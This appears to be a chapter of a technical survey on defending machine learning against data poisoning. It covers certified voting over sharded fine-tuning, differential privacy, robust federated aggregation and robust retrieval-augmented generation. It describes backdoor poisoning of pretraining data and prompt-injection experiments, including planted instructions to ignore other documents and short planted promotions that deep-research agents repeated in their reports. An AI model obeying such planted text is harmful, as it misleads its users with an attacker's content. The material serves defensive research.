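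Ghitu and Wicker tested this with 50,000 examples of calls to 150 tools. They split the examples into 500 shards of 100 and used each shard to fine-tune a copy of a model with about a billion parameters. For the median test case, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes, equivalent to 0.5% of the data, to obtain a different call. The maximum with 500 shards is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. About a third of the calls were wrong, and a certificate can be just as strong for those calls.

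The vote took a lot of computation. One answer took 0.3 seconds before fine-tuning and 150 seconds with all 500 models running in turn on one graphics processor. Running them in parallel would cut this to 0.3 seconds but need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times as fast, because the models could share the earlier layers. With this change, accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

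The vote also resisted poisoning far beyond what its certificates cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, attacks that had worked 40% to 48% of the time on single models worked less than 6% of the time on a vote of 20. No certificate applies because the poisoned examples reach every shard, so the result is evidence about these attacks only. Each of the 20 models also had only 250 training steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so part of the improvement may have come from the models learning less overall, including from the poisoned examples.

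### Certifying one model's training

Another approach trains a single model and tracks how far poisoning could have moved its parameters. For each parameter, the method calculates a range that contains every value the parameter could have reached if an attacker had changed up to k examples. An answer is certified if every model within those ranges would give it. The model learns from all the data, and running it takes no more compute than usual.

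However, the ranges widen with every step. Suppose the operator clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1 for every parameter, and trains with batches of 1,000 and a step size of 0.01. If 10 examples in a batch are false, they can shift a parameter by at most 0.01 × 2 × 10/1,000, or 0.0002, in one step. After 10,000 steps the possible shift is 2, enough to ruin most networks. The true range is wider, because the genuine examples' gradients depend on parameters that are now uncertain.

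Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who developed a competing method, say the resulting guarantees become too loose to be useful after just a few steps, especially with more than two classes. They add that the method's developers have tested it only on small networks. An earlier exact method avoids the looseness but can handle only a few hundred training examples. Splitting the data gives weaker models, but its guarantee doesn't loosen as training goes on, because the proof doesn't depend on what happens inside a shard.

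### What this offers for pretraining

Ghitu and Wicker split only the fine-tuning data, so all 500 of their models started from the same pretrained model. If that model had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it. The models might then vote unanimously for the attacker's call, which would get the largest possible certificate. Clean later training can't be relied on to remove such a backdoor, as Hu and colleagues found with the agents they trained. The certificates for tool calls are therefore useful to an operator who trusts the pretrained model but not the fine-tuning data.

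Protecting pretraining would mean splitting the pretraining data. Certifying a decision against 250 planted documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 shards even if the models always agree. The 13-billion-parameter model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split among 501 shards, those tokens would come to 519 million per shard, enough to train a 26-million-parameter model at the study's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. If the models typically split 70% to 30%, the operator would need 1,253 shards, and each model would be even smaller.

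The main obstacle is quality, because a vote among 501 models this small can't match one large model. Computing power is less of a problem. The small models would have 13 billion parameters between them, so running them all would take about as much computation as running the original. Training them would take far less, because each would read only its own shard.

Larger training sets help somewhat, because the number of shards needed depends on how many documents the attacker plants, not the size of the corpus. With 26 trillion tokens, 501 shards would have 52 billion each, enough for models of 2.6 billion parameters. Those might be useful for narrow tasks, but the alternative is a single model trained on 500 times as much text. An attacker who can keep adding documents would also eventually exceed any fixed limit on how many the vote can tolerate.

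If the lethal dose conjecture extends to generated text, no defence will avoid this problem entirely. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents would require a learner that can answer correctly from only 1/250 of the corpus, up to a constant factor. That may be realistic for simple questions, but it is much less likely for the hardest ones, where developers use the whole corpus because more data still improves the answers.

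A small number of shards could still make attacks harder. Splitting the 260 billion tokens into 10 shards would allow models of 1.3 billion parameters, within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. The 250 planted documents would average about 25 per shard, well below the 100 that failed in their experiments. An attacker would probably need more than 600 documents to control six of the ten models, or more than 1,000 if they couldn't target particular shards. But these are estimates for one known attack, and the certificate for 10 shards covers at most 5 changes. A stronger guarantee would require proving how many planted documents each model can withstand, and the calculation by Mohgaonkar and colleagues provides such a proof only for flipped labels.

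## Differential privacy as a limit on each record

Voting limits the effect of a record by keeping it out of most of the models, which leaves each model with less data to learn from. Differential privacy lets a single model learn from all the records and uses random noise to limit each record's effect on it. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. The US Census Bureau now uses it to meet its legal duty to protect privacy, as Georgiev and Hopkins note in *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022).

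A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and 7.4 for ε = 2.

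This inequality protects secrecy because a result that was almost as likely without a record reveals little about that record. It holds for every possible record, including one an attacker has made up, and for every outcome, including the one the attacker wants. The guarantee therefore also limits how much any one record can influence the result.

The usual way to meet this guarantee is to add noise in proportion to the most that one record can move the result. In the earlier example of loan scores clipped to between 36 and 56, one record can move the result by at most 2.2 points. Suppose the lender adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2.2/ε. Shifting this distribution by 2.2 points changes its density anywhere by a factor of at most e^ε, so the result is differentially private with δ = 0.

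With ε = 1, the honest mean of 46 plus noise reaches the refusal threshold of 50 with probability 8.3%. If one source reports 100 instead of 40, the clipped mean rises to 47.8 and the probability rises to 18.4%, which is below the guarantee's limit of 22.5%.

Even without an attack, the noise now makes the lender refuse this loan one time in twelve. With ε = 0.1, the noise would have a scale of 22 points, which would make the average of nine scores useless. With 900 scores the scale would be 0.22 points, so strong privacy adds little error to an average when there is plenty of data.

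### Several poisoned records

When δ = 0, changing one record multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by at most e^ε. If that probability is p on clean data, an attacker who controls k records can raise it to at most e^(kε) · p.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the system makes a bad decision 1% of the time on clean data. Ten poisoned records can raise this to at most 2.7%, and 30 can raise it to at most 20%. For 50 records the formula gives 148%, which is no limit at all. (Applying the inequality to good decisions instead gives a limit of 99.3%, which is hardly better.)

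When δ is above zero, each step also adds δ, and later steps multiply what earlier steps added. The total added is δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With δ = 0.00001, this is 0.2 percentage points for 30 records.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use the bound to derive the minimum number of records an attacker needs. When δ = 0, multiplying the probability of an outcome by τ takes at least ln(τ)/ε records. With ε = 0.1, doubling the probability takes at least 7 records, and raising it tenfold takes at least 24. In their proof, the attacker knows all the data, the training method and the noise distribution, but not the noise actually drawn.

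They also attacked two kinds of private learner by adjusting the poisoned records with gradient descent. The attacks worked once they altered enough records, but did less damage than the bound allows. Differential privacy may protect better than the theory guarantees, or a stronger attack may exist.

### Training a model privately

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) adapted the idea to neural networks. Each round of private training goes as follows.

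1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g/max(1, ‖g‖/C). With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
5. Move the parameters by a small multiple of the result.
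6. Add the round's privacy loss to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen budget.

Developers often clip gradients to keep training stable, but usually after averaging them. This limits the size of the step but not how much of it comes from one example.

The running total matters because every round reuses the data. Adding up the ε of each round would give 1,000 for 100,000 rounds at 0.01 each, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee. The 2016 paper introduced the moments accountant, which tracks the noise more closely and gives a much smaller proven total for the same training run.

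### Differences from a robust average

A robust rule can be very sensitive to an ordinary input. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out that privacy requires a rule to be insensitive to ordinary inputs too, on every dataset, whereas robustness guarantees assume something about the distribution of honest data. If five loan scores are 20 and four are 80, changing one score from 20 to 80 raises the median by 60 points. Anyone who saw the median could then learn a lot about that score.

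Dwork and Lei (2008), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, deal with this by testing the data first. Their private median algorithm divides the number line into bins, counts how many records would have to change to move the median out of its bin, and adds noise to that count. If the noisy count is high enough, the algorithm releases the median with noise matched to the bin's width. Otherwise, it returns "No Reply". For the split loan scores, changing one record is enough to move the median out of its bin, so the algorithm would almost certainly return "No Reply".

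Private training also has a weakness that robust averaging doesn't, because it clips every gradient but discards none. If k compromised examples in a batch of B all push the same way, they can shift the average by up to 2kC/B, and the noise doesn't cancel this shift. If a fifth of the examples are compromised, the shift can be 0.4C regardless of batch size.

Differential privacy also gives a weaker kind of guarantee than a certificate from a vote, which rules out any change to an answer. With differential privacy, one poisoned record can still change the result in an unlucky run.

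### From robust rules to private ones and back

Dwork and Lei started from the influence function. A rule with bounded influence usually moves little when one record changes, so a little noise can hide the change. They produced private versions of the median, the trimmed mean, a measure of spread and two kinds of regression, each with its own proof.

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives a general recipe for turning a robust rule into a private one. For every possible result, the recipe counts how many inputs would have to change for the robust rule to return something close to that result. It then picks a result at random, with each result's probability shrinking exponentially as its count rises. This count is the equivalent of a flip count for a rule that outputs a number instead of a decision.

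The table applies a simplified version to the median of the nine original loan scores. This version allows only whole-number results and gives each a weight of e^(−count).

| Possible result | Sources that would have to change | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0 | 1 |
| 45, 47 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 44, 48, 49 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 42, 43, 50 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 40, 41, 51 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Any other score from 0 to 100 | 5 | 0.007 |

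Changing one source changes each count by at most one. Each weight, and the sum of all the weights, therefore changes by a factor of at most e, which makes the choice private with ε = 2. The result is between 44 and 49 about 73% of the time. But it is below 40 or above 51 about 20% of the time, because there are 89 possible results in those ranges and each is only five changes away. With 900 sources' scores in the same proportions, those results would be about 450 changes away and would almost never come up.

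The recipe is accurate because a robust rule can't return a distant result unless many inputs change. To estimate the mean of normal data in d dimensions to within α, it needs about d/α² records for accuracy and another d/(αε) for privacy, ignoring constants and a term for the range of possible answers. For α = 0.1 and ε = 1, privacy increases the number of records needed by about a tenth.

The basic recipe requires the possible answers to lie in a bounded range when δ = 0, and computing the counts can take exponential time, although Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for normally distributed data. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the result to properties of the sample itself, such as its mean.

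Georgiev and Hopkins prove, as a partial converse, that a private method is robust if it almost never fails on clean data. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and 100 of 1,000 records are false. The false records can multiply the failure rate by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a method that fails less than once in 2.2 million runs on clean data fails less than 1% of the time with the false records included. If 1,000 of 10,000 records are false, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, and the failure rate on clean data would have to be below 1 in 10⁴⁵. Georgiev and Hopkins show that the best private methods for several statistical problems fail this rarely. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network.

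### The cost for a language model

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a language model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences.

They compare it with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. The four tests below cover school science, completing descriptions of everyday situations, social common sense and trivia.

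| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3% | 61.0% | 49.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1% | 47.9% | not given | 6.0% |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years of progress, though part of it comes from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from privacy.

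*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma but the same mixture of training data. The researchers had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check the claims. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 and 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predate the articles. The checking model's judgments about whether a source supported a claim often differed from those of human annotators, so the gaps between models are more informative than the exact percentages.

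This privacy guarantee gives little proven protection against poisoning. With ε = 2, each planted sequence can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 7.4, so the bound allows seven of them to make a one-in-a-million outcome certain. For the 250 planted documents in the backdoor attack from the last section, the factor would be at least e⁵⁰⁰. The general formula overestimates the possible effect when training uses random batches, and analyzing groups of records directly can give a tighter limit.

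Repetition weakens the guarantee further, because the guarantee treats each copy of a document as a separate record and VaultGemma's training data could include up to seven copies. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested about a million training samples and found no text that the model had memorised. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that appear at least five times in a large public text collection. When given the first half of each passage, VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly for 7.6% of these passages, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

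### What private models fail to learn

VaultGemma scored only 3 points below Gemma 3 on social common sense but 28.5 points below it on trivia. Common sense appears throughout the training data, while a piece of trivia may appear in only a few sequences.

Training used each sequence about four times, so one sequence can push the summed gradients by at most 4C. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.61C per step, which grows to about 194C over 100,000 steps. By this rough calculation, about 50 sequences that all push the same way each time would match the noise, and 250 planted sequences could push five times as hard as the noise. The noise alone might therefore not stop them.

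In their announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model essentially does not know a fact found in only one sequence but can generally provide one found in many. Ramesh and colleagues tested how many repetitions are enough by training the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts. Without differential privacy, GPT-2 learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, or 900 in all. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. The test used only five facts at each frequency, and a larger dataset would need less noise for the same ε.

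Models trained with differential privacy also produce false claims in place of facts they haven't learned. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then had it write about recent AI topics. When they fine-tuned it without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. With differential privacy at ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, about the same as the 32.9% before fine-tuning.

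Differential privacy can make a model learn less about rare kinds of people or cases, just as it can with rare facts. Training would clip the children's hospital's gradients like everyone else's, and the noise would hide more of its contribution because it has fewer records.

### Combining privacy with robust aggregation

In shared training, contributors who don't trust the server with their updates can each add noise before sending them, which is called local differential privacy. But a robust rule relies on honest updates being close together, and the noise spreads them out.

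Suppose a model has a million parameters and each contributor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The noise adds 100 to the variance of the honest updates. If two of ten contributors are compromised, even the smallest possible robustness coefficient, 0.33, allows an error of √(0.33 × 100), or 5.8, from the noise alone.

*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work proving that this extra training error is unavoidable when a system needs both differential privacy and Byzantine robustness. The paper also finds that more noise worsens generalization when privacy is weak but improves it when privacy is strong. Under strong privacy, attackers can no longer tell whether a particular record is present, so they can't react to it. Better generalization in this sense doesn't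 mean that the model is more accurate overall, because a model that has learned nothing does equally badly on old and new data.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* proposes an algorithm that combines robust aggregation with clipping and two kinds of momentum. The algorithm matches the best known convergence rates when there are no attackers or no privacy requirement, but it can't remove the conflict between robustness and privacy when both are needed.

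*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) measured the conflict in a simulation of 20 institutions, 5 of which reversed and doubled their updates. The task was to detect a minority class that made up 30% of the cases. The F1 score combines the share of minority cases found with the share of alarms that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 score for the minority class |
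|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attack | 84.1% | 0.72 |
| Mean | 67.7% | 0.03 |
| Mean with privacy | 66.3% | 0.02 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7% | 0.39 |
| Trimmed mean with privacy | 65.1% | 0.12 |

Differential privacy alone gave no protection against this attack, and adding it to the trimmed mean removed most of the trimmed mean's benefit for the minority class. The combined method was less accurate than always guessing the majority class, which would have been right about 70% of the time. When Nayak increased the noise until ε fell below about 10, the trimmed mean's advantage over the private mean shrank further.

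The result fits the theory, but the numbers are weak evidence because they come from one synthetic dataset. The reported values of ε are also too low, because Nayak's formula assumes that one institution in twenty takes part in each round, but all twenty did. Without that assumption, the formula gives an ε of about 186 instead of 9.3 for the run in the table, so the combined method lost most of its benefit while providing almost no privacy.

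## Answers drawn from retrieved documents

Careful training does not protect a model from false text supplied with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, the language model usually reads the question and perhaps ten retrieved documents as one text. The model itself aggregates the documents, and nothing in how it does so limits how much one document can change the answer.

A bad document can state a falsehood, for example that a bridge opened in 1952 when it opened in 1932. It can also carry out a prompt injection attack by including an instruction, such as to ignore the other documents. The instruction is more serious because it can change how the model reads the other documents, whereas an attacker who controls one value in a mean can't change the other values.

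Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, put one malicious passage among the ten retrieved for each question about recent news. Without an attack, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 61% of the questions correctly. When the malicious passage contained an instruction, the model answered 1% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 97%. When the passage only stated a falsehood, the model answered 9% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 76%.

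Unlike a mean or a median, the answer also depends on the order of the documents. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten documents, and another model scored them out of 100. The average score was 81 without an attack, 66 when the first document contained a planted instruction, and 10 when the last document did.

### Thirteen words on one page

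Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a Cornell Tech study, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether drawing on dozens of pages dilutes the influence of a bad one.

The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. They chose topics where people often rely on other users' advice and where manipulation could be profitable. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from eight platforms with user-written content, and more than half of those came from Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for more than one question, and one YouTube video came up for 11 questions comparing products.

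The researchers' software intercepted the search results. Whenever a chosen page appeared, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract the agent saw, so the researchers published nothing false. The table gives the results with one altered page per topic.

| Agent | Search returned the page | Report cited the page | Report named the invention | Named it, if search returned the page |
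|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The last column shows that 38% to 51% of reports named the invention in runs where the search returned the altered page. Over all runs, 22% to 37% did. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes the 38% to 51% range as the share of reports that cited the attacker's text.

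Thirteen words are about half the length of a typical search extract, so they made up much of what the agent saw of that page. In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and three pages per topic had about 130 words planted at the end. The planted text was only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved, yet reports named the invention in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the search returned an altered page.

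The attack worked less often on some topics. When the search returned the altered page, the agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The samples were small, with about 16 questions per topic.

The test doesn't show how long a real planted comment would survive. Moderators might delete it, and a search engine might never show it. The agents also wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be less likely to repeat what a planted comment says. But moderators of a forum about medical supplements reported real attempts of this kind after an early draft of the study appeared. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through one agent, and 10% of its reports named a compound that does not exist.

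### Filters that failed or had a cost

The simplest defence is to block all eight platforms. That stops any attack through them, but it removes honest first-hand advice and leaves other editable sites open. With blocking, Co-STORM used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5, and another model's rating of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues say that blocking degrades quality, though the loss they measured was very small. They add that their measures may miss what the reports lost, and they may be right about advice on, say, dealing with a cable company.

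A second kind of filter looks for unnatural wording, which exposes planted text produced by an optimisation program. Here the planted text read more smoothly than ordinary posts, so a filter that removed the oddest text would have removed honest posts and kept the attacker's text.

The researchers also checked whether the finished reports looked unusual. A poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions in the same topic were to each other. This is a weak test, since two reports on the same question ought to be similar, but it shows that the attack left most of the text unchanged. In practice, an operator would have no clean report to compare with.

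Another model could read each page and judge whether someone had planted text in it. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would take 7% to 11% more model calls if it checked only user-written pages and 33% to 61% more if it checked all pages. They did not measure how many planted texts it would catch.

### An audit that found almost no Reddit

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, found far less reliance on user-written pages. They put 1,000 questions from Reddit advice communities to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search available. Only 18 of 4,932 citations, or 0.4%, pointed to Reddit. The models cited official and medical sites, such as those of the US tax authority and the Mayo Clinic, much more often. When the models could choose whether to search, GPT-4o-mini did so for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%. When they had to search, 7 of their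 4,170 citations pointed to Reddit.

The audit counted only citations to Reddit, while the Cornell figures of 17% to 23% cover every page retrieved from eight platforms. Many of the audit's questions were about health, law or money, which official pages cover, but few official pages rank brunch restaurants.

The choice of system probably matters more than either difference. Zhang and colleagues also put their own 176 questions to two commercial agents. User-written pages made up 3 of 748 citations (again 0.4%) from OpenAI's agent and 623 of 5,157 (12.1%) from Google's Gemini Deep Research. Both agents received the same questions, so the thirtyfold gap must come from how they find, select or cite sources. The two studies' results for OpenAI's systems are therefore consistent, but neither study supports a general claim about AI search.

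A low citation rate doesn't prove that a system is safe, because a page can affect an answer that doesn't cite it. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on the commercial agents without publishing false text on the live web, which they considered unethical.

### Answering from each document separately

In 2024 Xiang and colleagues proposed RobustRAG, the first method with a proven limit on how much a bad document can change free-text answers. It takes the split-and-vote approach used on training data and applies it to the documents retrieved for one question.

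1. Divide the retrieved documents into groups. In the main tests, each document was its own group.
2. Have the model answer the question from each group alone, or reply "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting a keyword only once per answer.
4. Keep the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. For short answers the threshold was 0.2n or 3, whichever is smaller, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know".
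5. Ask the model the question again, giving it only the kept keywords and no documents.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the search returns ten documents. Five correctly give the year as 1932, one gives 1931 because of a misprint, three contain nothing relevant, and an attacker controls the tenth.

| Answer from the attacker's document | Answers counted | Threshold | Keywords kept |
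|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 7 | 1.4 | 1932 |
| 1931 | 7 | 1.4 | 1931, 1932 |
| 1932 | 7 | 1.4 | 1932 |
| "I don't know" | 6 | 1.2 | 1932 |

The attacker can't get 1952 into the final prompt. An instruction in the document also fails, because it affects only the answer from that document. The attacker can at most add the keyword 1931, which an honest document had already supplied. To certify the answer, the procedure runs the final step with each possible keyword list, here "1932" and "1931, 1932". If the model answers 1932 both times, no wording of the tenth document can make the system answer incorrectly.

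The protection depends on how many honest documents contain an answer. If only two of them contained 1932 and the other seven had nothing relevant, n would be 3 and the threshold 0.6. A keyword from a single document would then pass, and the model would have to choose between 1932 and 1952. With these settings, at least five honest answers are needed to keep out a word that only the attacker supplies.

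The second version works one token at a time. The model predicts the next token from each relevant document separately, and the rule adds up the probabilities. Suppose, treating each year as one token, that the five correct documents each give 1932 a probability of 0.9 and 1931 a probability of 0.1, while the misprinted one gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The totals are 4.7 and 1.3. Because no probability can exceed 1, a document added by an attacker can raise the total for 1931 to at most 2.3, and 1932 still wins. This is equivalent to the clipped mean, with a range of 0 to 1. For longer texts, the rule can also require a minimum lead. If the lead is too small, the rule uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents, which the attacker can't influence directly.

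Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a collection of news questions, using the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and ten Google results per question. The keyword version answered 71% of the questions correctly without an attack, and 38% were certified against one malicious passage. The ordinary system answered 69% correctly, a difference too small to mean much on 100 questions, and had no certified answers. The token version answered 62% correctly, with 37% certified. Without documents, the model answered only 8% correctly, so nearly all of the performance came from the search results.

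Against the two attacks in the experiments, the keyword version still got 72% right, almost twice the certified 38%. Unlike the certificate for a vote among models trained on separate data, this one requires documents known to be clean and the correct answer. The 38% therefore applies to a set of test questions, and a user can't use it to judge whether a particular live answer is safe.

Any such guarantee is possible only if the honest passages that help answer the question outnumber the malicious ones. Otherwise, as Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person who had only the passages could not tell which answer was right. In their tests, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

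### Choosing documents that agree

RobustRAG keeps only keywords or token probabilities from the documents, which works better for short answers, such as dates, than for long ones, such as biographies. With keywords, the average score for biographies fell from 78 to 65 out of 100 even without an attack. Later methods mostly try to find a trustworthy set of documents and let the model read those in full.

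ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The method then picks the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties by search rank. For the bridge, it would pick the five documents that say 1932.

If the contradiction checker never made mistakes, this method would find exactly the honest documents whenever they were all relevant and in the majority. With an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of including a bad document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. Their proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are bad and that the checker's error rates are low. The checker must wrongly flag two honest answers as contradictory less than one time in 2m, where m is the number of honest documents.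 That is 1 in 16 for eight honest documents and 1 in 80 for forty, so adding documents strengthens the promised protection but makes the condition harder to meet. The checker they used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so it is unclear whether real searches meet the condition.

The proof also assumes that the attacker's answer contradicts the honest ones. This is reasonable for a question such as what year a bridge opened, but less so for recommendations, because a page that praises an invented restaurant need not contradict a page that praises a real one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the poisoned report recommended the invented restaurant alongside real ones.

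For longer lists of documents, Shen and colleagues take 20 random samples of two documents each and look for agreement among the resulting answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. With 50 documents, the top one appears in about four of the 20 samples on average, while the last one appears in any sample for only about 2% of questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 77% without an attack, 77% with an instruction planted in the last document, and 69% with one planted in the first. The benefit therefore depends on search engines keeping attackers' documents away from the top of the list.

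### Looking for outliers among documents

Two methods from 2026 measure distances between documents instead of comparing answers, much as a server measures distances between model updates. They can do this because language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to measure how each document shifts the internal representation of the question. It subtracts the average shift, finds the geometric median of what remains and drops documents whose shifts point in an unusual direction. The answering model then reads at most half of the documents, five out of ten.

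RAGSentinel provably selects five honest documents from ten if fewer than half of the ten are bad, the honest ones cluster together, and every bad one is clearly separated from every honest one. The proof's exact conditions are strict. The method subtracts the average of all ten shifts, so the honest documents share a direction only to the extent that a bad one has pulled the average away from them. If one document in ten is bad, the conditions require its shift to lie more than 12.5 times as far from the honest average as any two honest shifts lie from each other. Ordinary web pages probably seldom agree that closely, so the case for RAGSentinel depends on its test results. With one bad document in ten, the main attacks succeeded on at most 11% of questions. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

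*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms all 56 possible sets of three from eight documents and represents each set as a vector. It then looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors and takes the set at its centre. The answering model receives a weighted average of the vectors for the three documents in that set.

The proof needs more than half of the sets to be free of bad documents. With one bad document, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, which is enough. With two, only 20 are, so the guarantee covers at most one bad document in eight. It limits the angle by which the selected vector can move, but does not directly limit how much the answer can change. In one test with Mistral, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Vectors 90 degrees apart have no similarity by this measure, so the limit still allows a large change in meaning.

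### Splitting documents before the search

All the methods so far act on documents the search has already returned. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, try to stop some bad documents from being returned. Attackers often add words to a page solely to make a retriever rank it highly for some question. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, represents each fragment as a vector and averages the vectors in different combinations. It runs the search once for each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often.

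Suppose a document has five fragments, two of which contain the added words, and RAGPart averages the fragments three at a time. Nine of the ten combinations include at least one bad fragment, but only three include both. If averaging dilutes a single bad fragment enough to make it harmless, only those three combinations are harmful, and the vote can exclude the document. This dilution is an assumption about how retrievers behave. Pathmanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that a majority of clean combinations is no guarantee when the search returns several documents, as it normally does.

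RAGPart can't stop a plain falsehood either. In the paper's example, a page saying that the capital of France is Berlin is highly relevant to a question about the capital of France. A retriever selects pages by relevance and can't check whether they are true.

The table summarizes the guarantees. The accuracy figures are for Mistral-7B without an attack, and those in brackets are for the same paper's undefended system. Set-ups differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

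| Method | What the proof limits | Main conditions | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords | The worst possible answer | Enough honest documents each contain the answer | 71% (69%), RealtimeQA |
| ReliabilityRAG | The chance of selecting a bad document | At most a fifth bad, few errors in spotting contradictions | 70% (64%), RealtimeQA |
| RAGSentinel | Whether any selected document is bad | Honest majority, bad documents far from a tight honest cluster | 69% (71%), Natural Questions |
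| PRA-RAG | The movement of a vector | Most sets of documents are clean | 60% (61%), Natural Questions |
| RAGPart | The number of bad combinations of fragments | One bad fragment in a combination does no harm | Tests stop at retrieval |

Only RobustRAG certifies the answer itself. In this table, the other methods come close to the undefended system's accuracy, but they don't in every setting. With Llama 3.1 on MS-MARCO, a collection of search-engine questions, RAGSentinel's accuracy was 72%, compared with 86% for the undefended system.

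### When bad documents fill the results

Each of these guarantees holds only if the number of bad documents among those retrieved is limited. Keeping bad documents to a small share of the whole collection doesn't ensure that. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five documents aimed at each test question to two scientific and medical collections. The five made up only 0.10% to 0.14% of a collection but took, on average, 3.6 to 5 of the top ten places. When five of the ten retrieved documents are bad, there is no honest majority, so every method in the table that needs one loses its guarantee.

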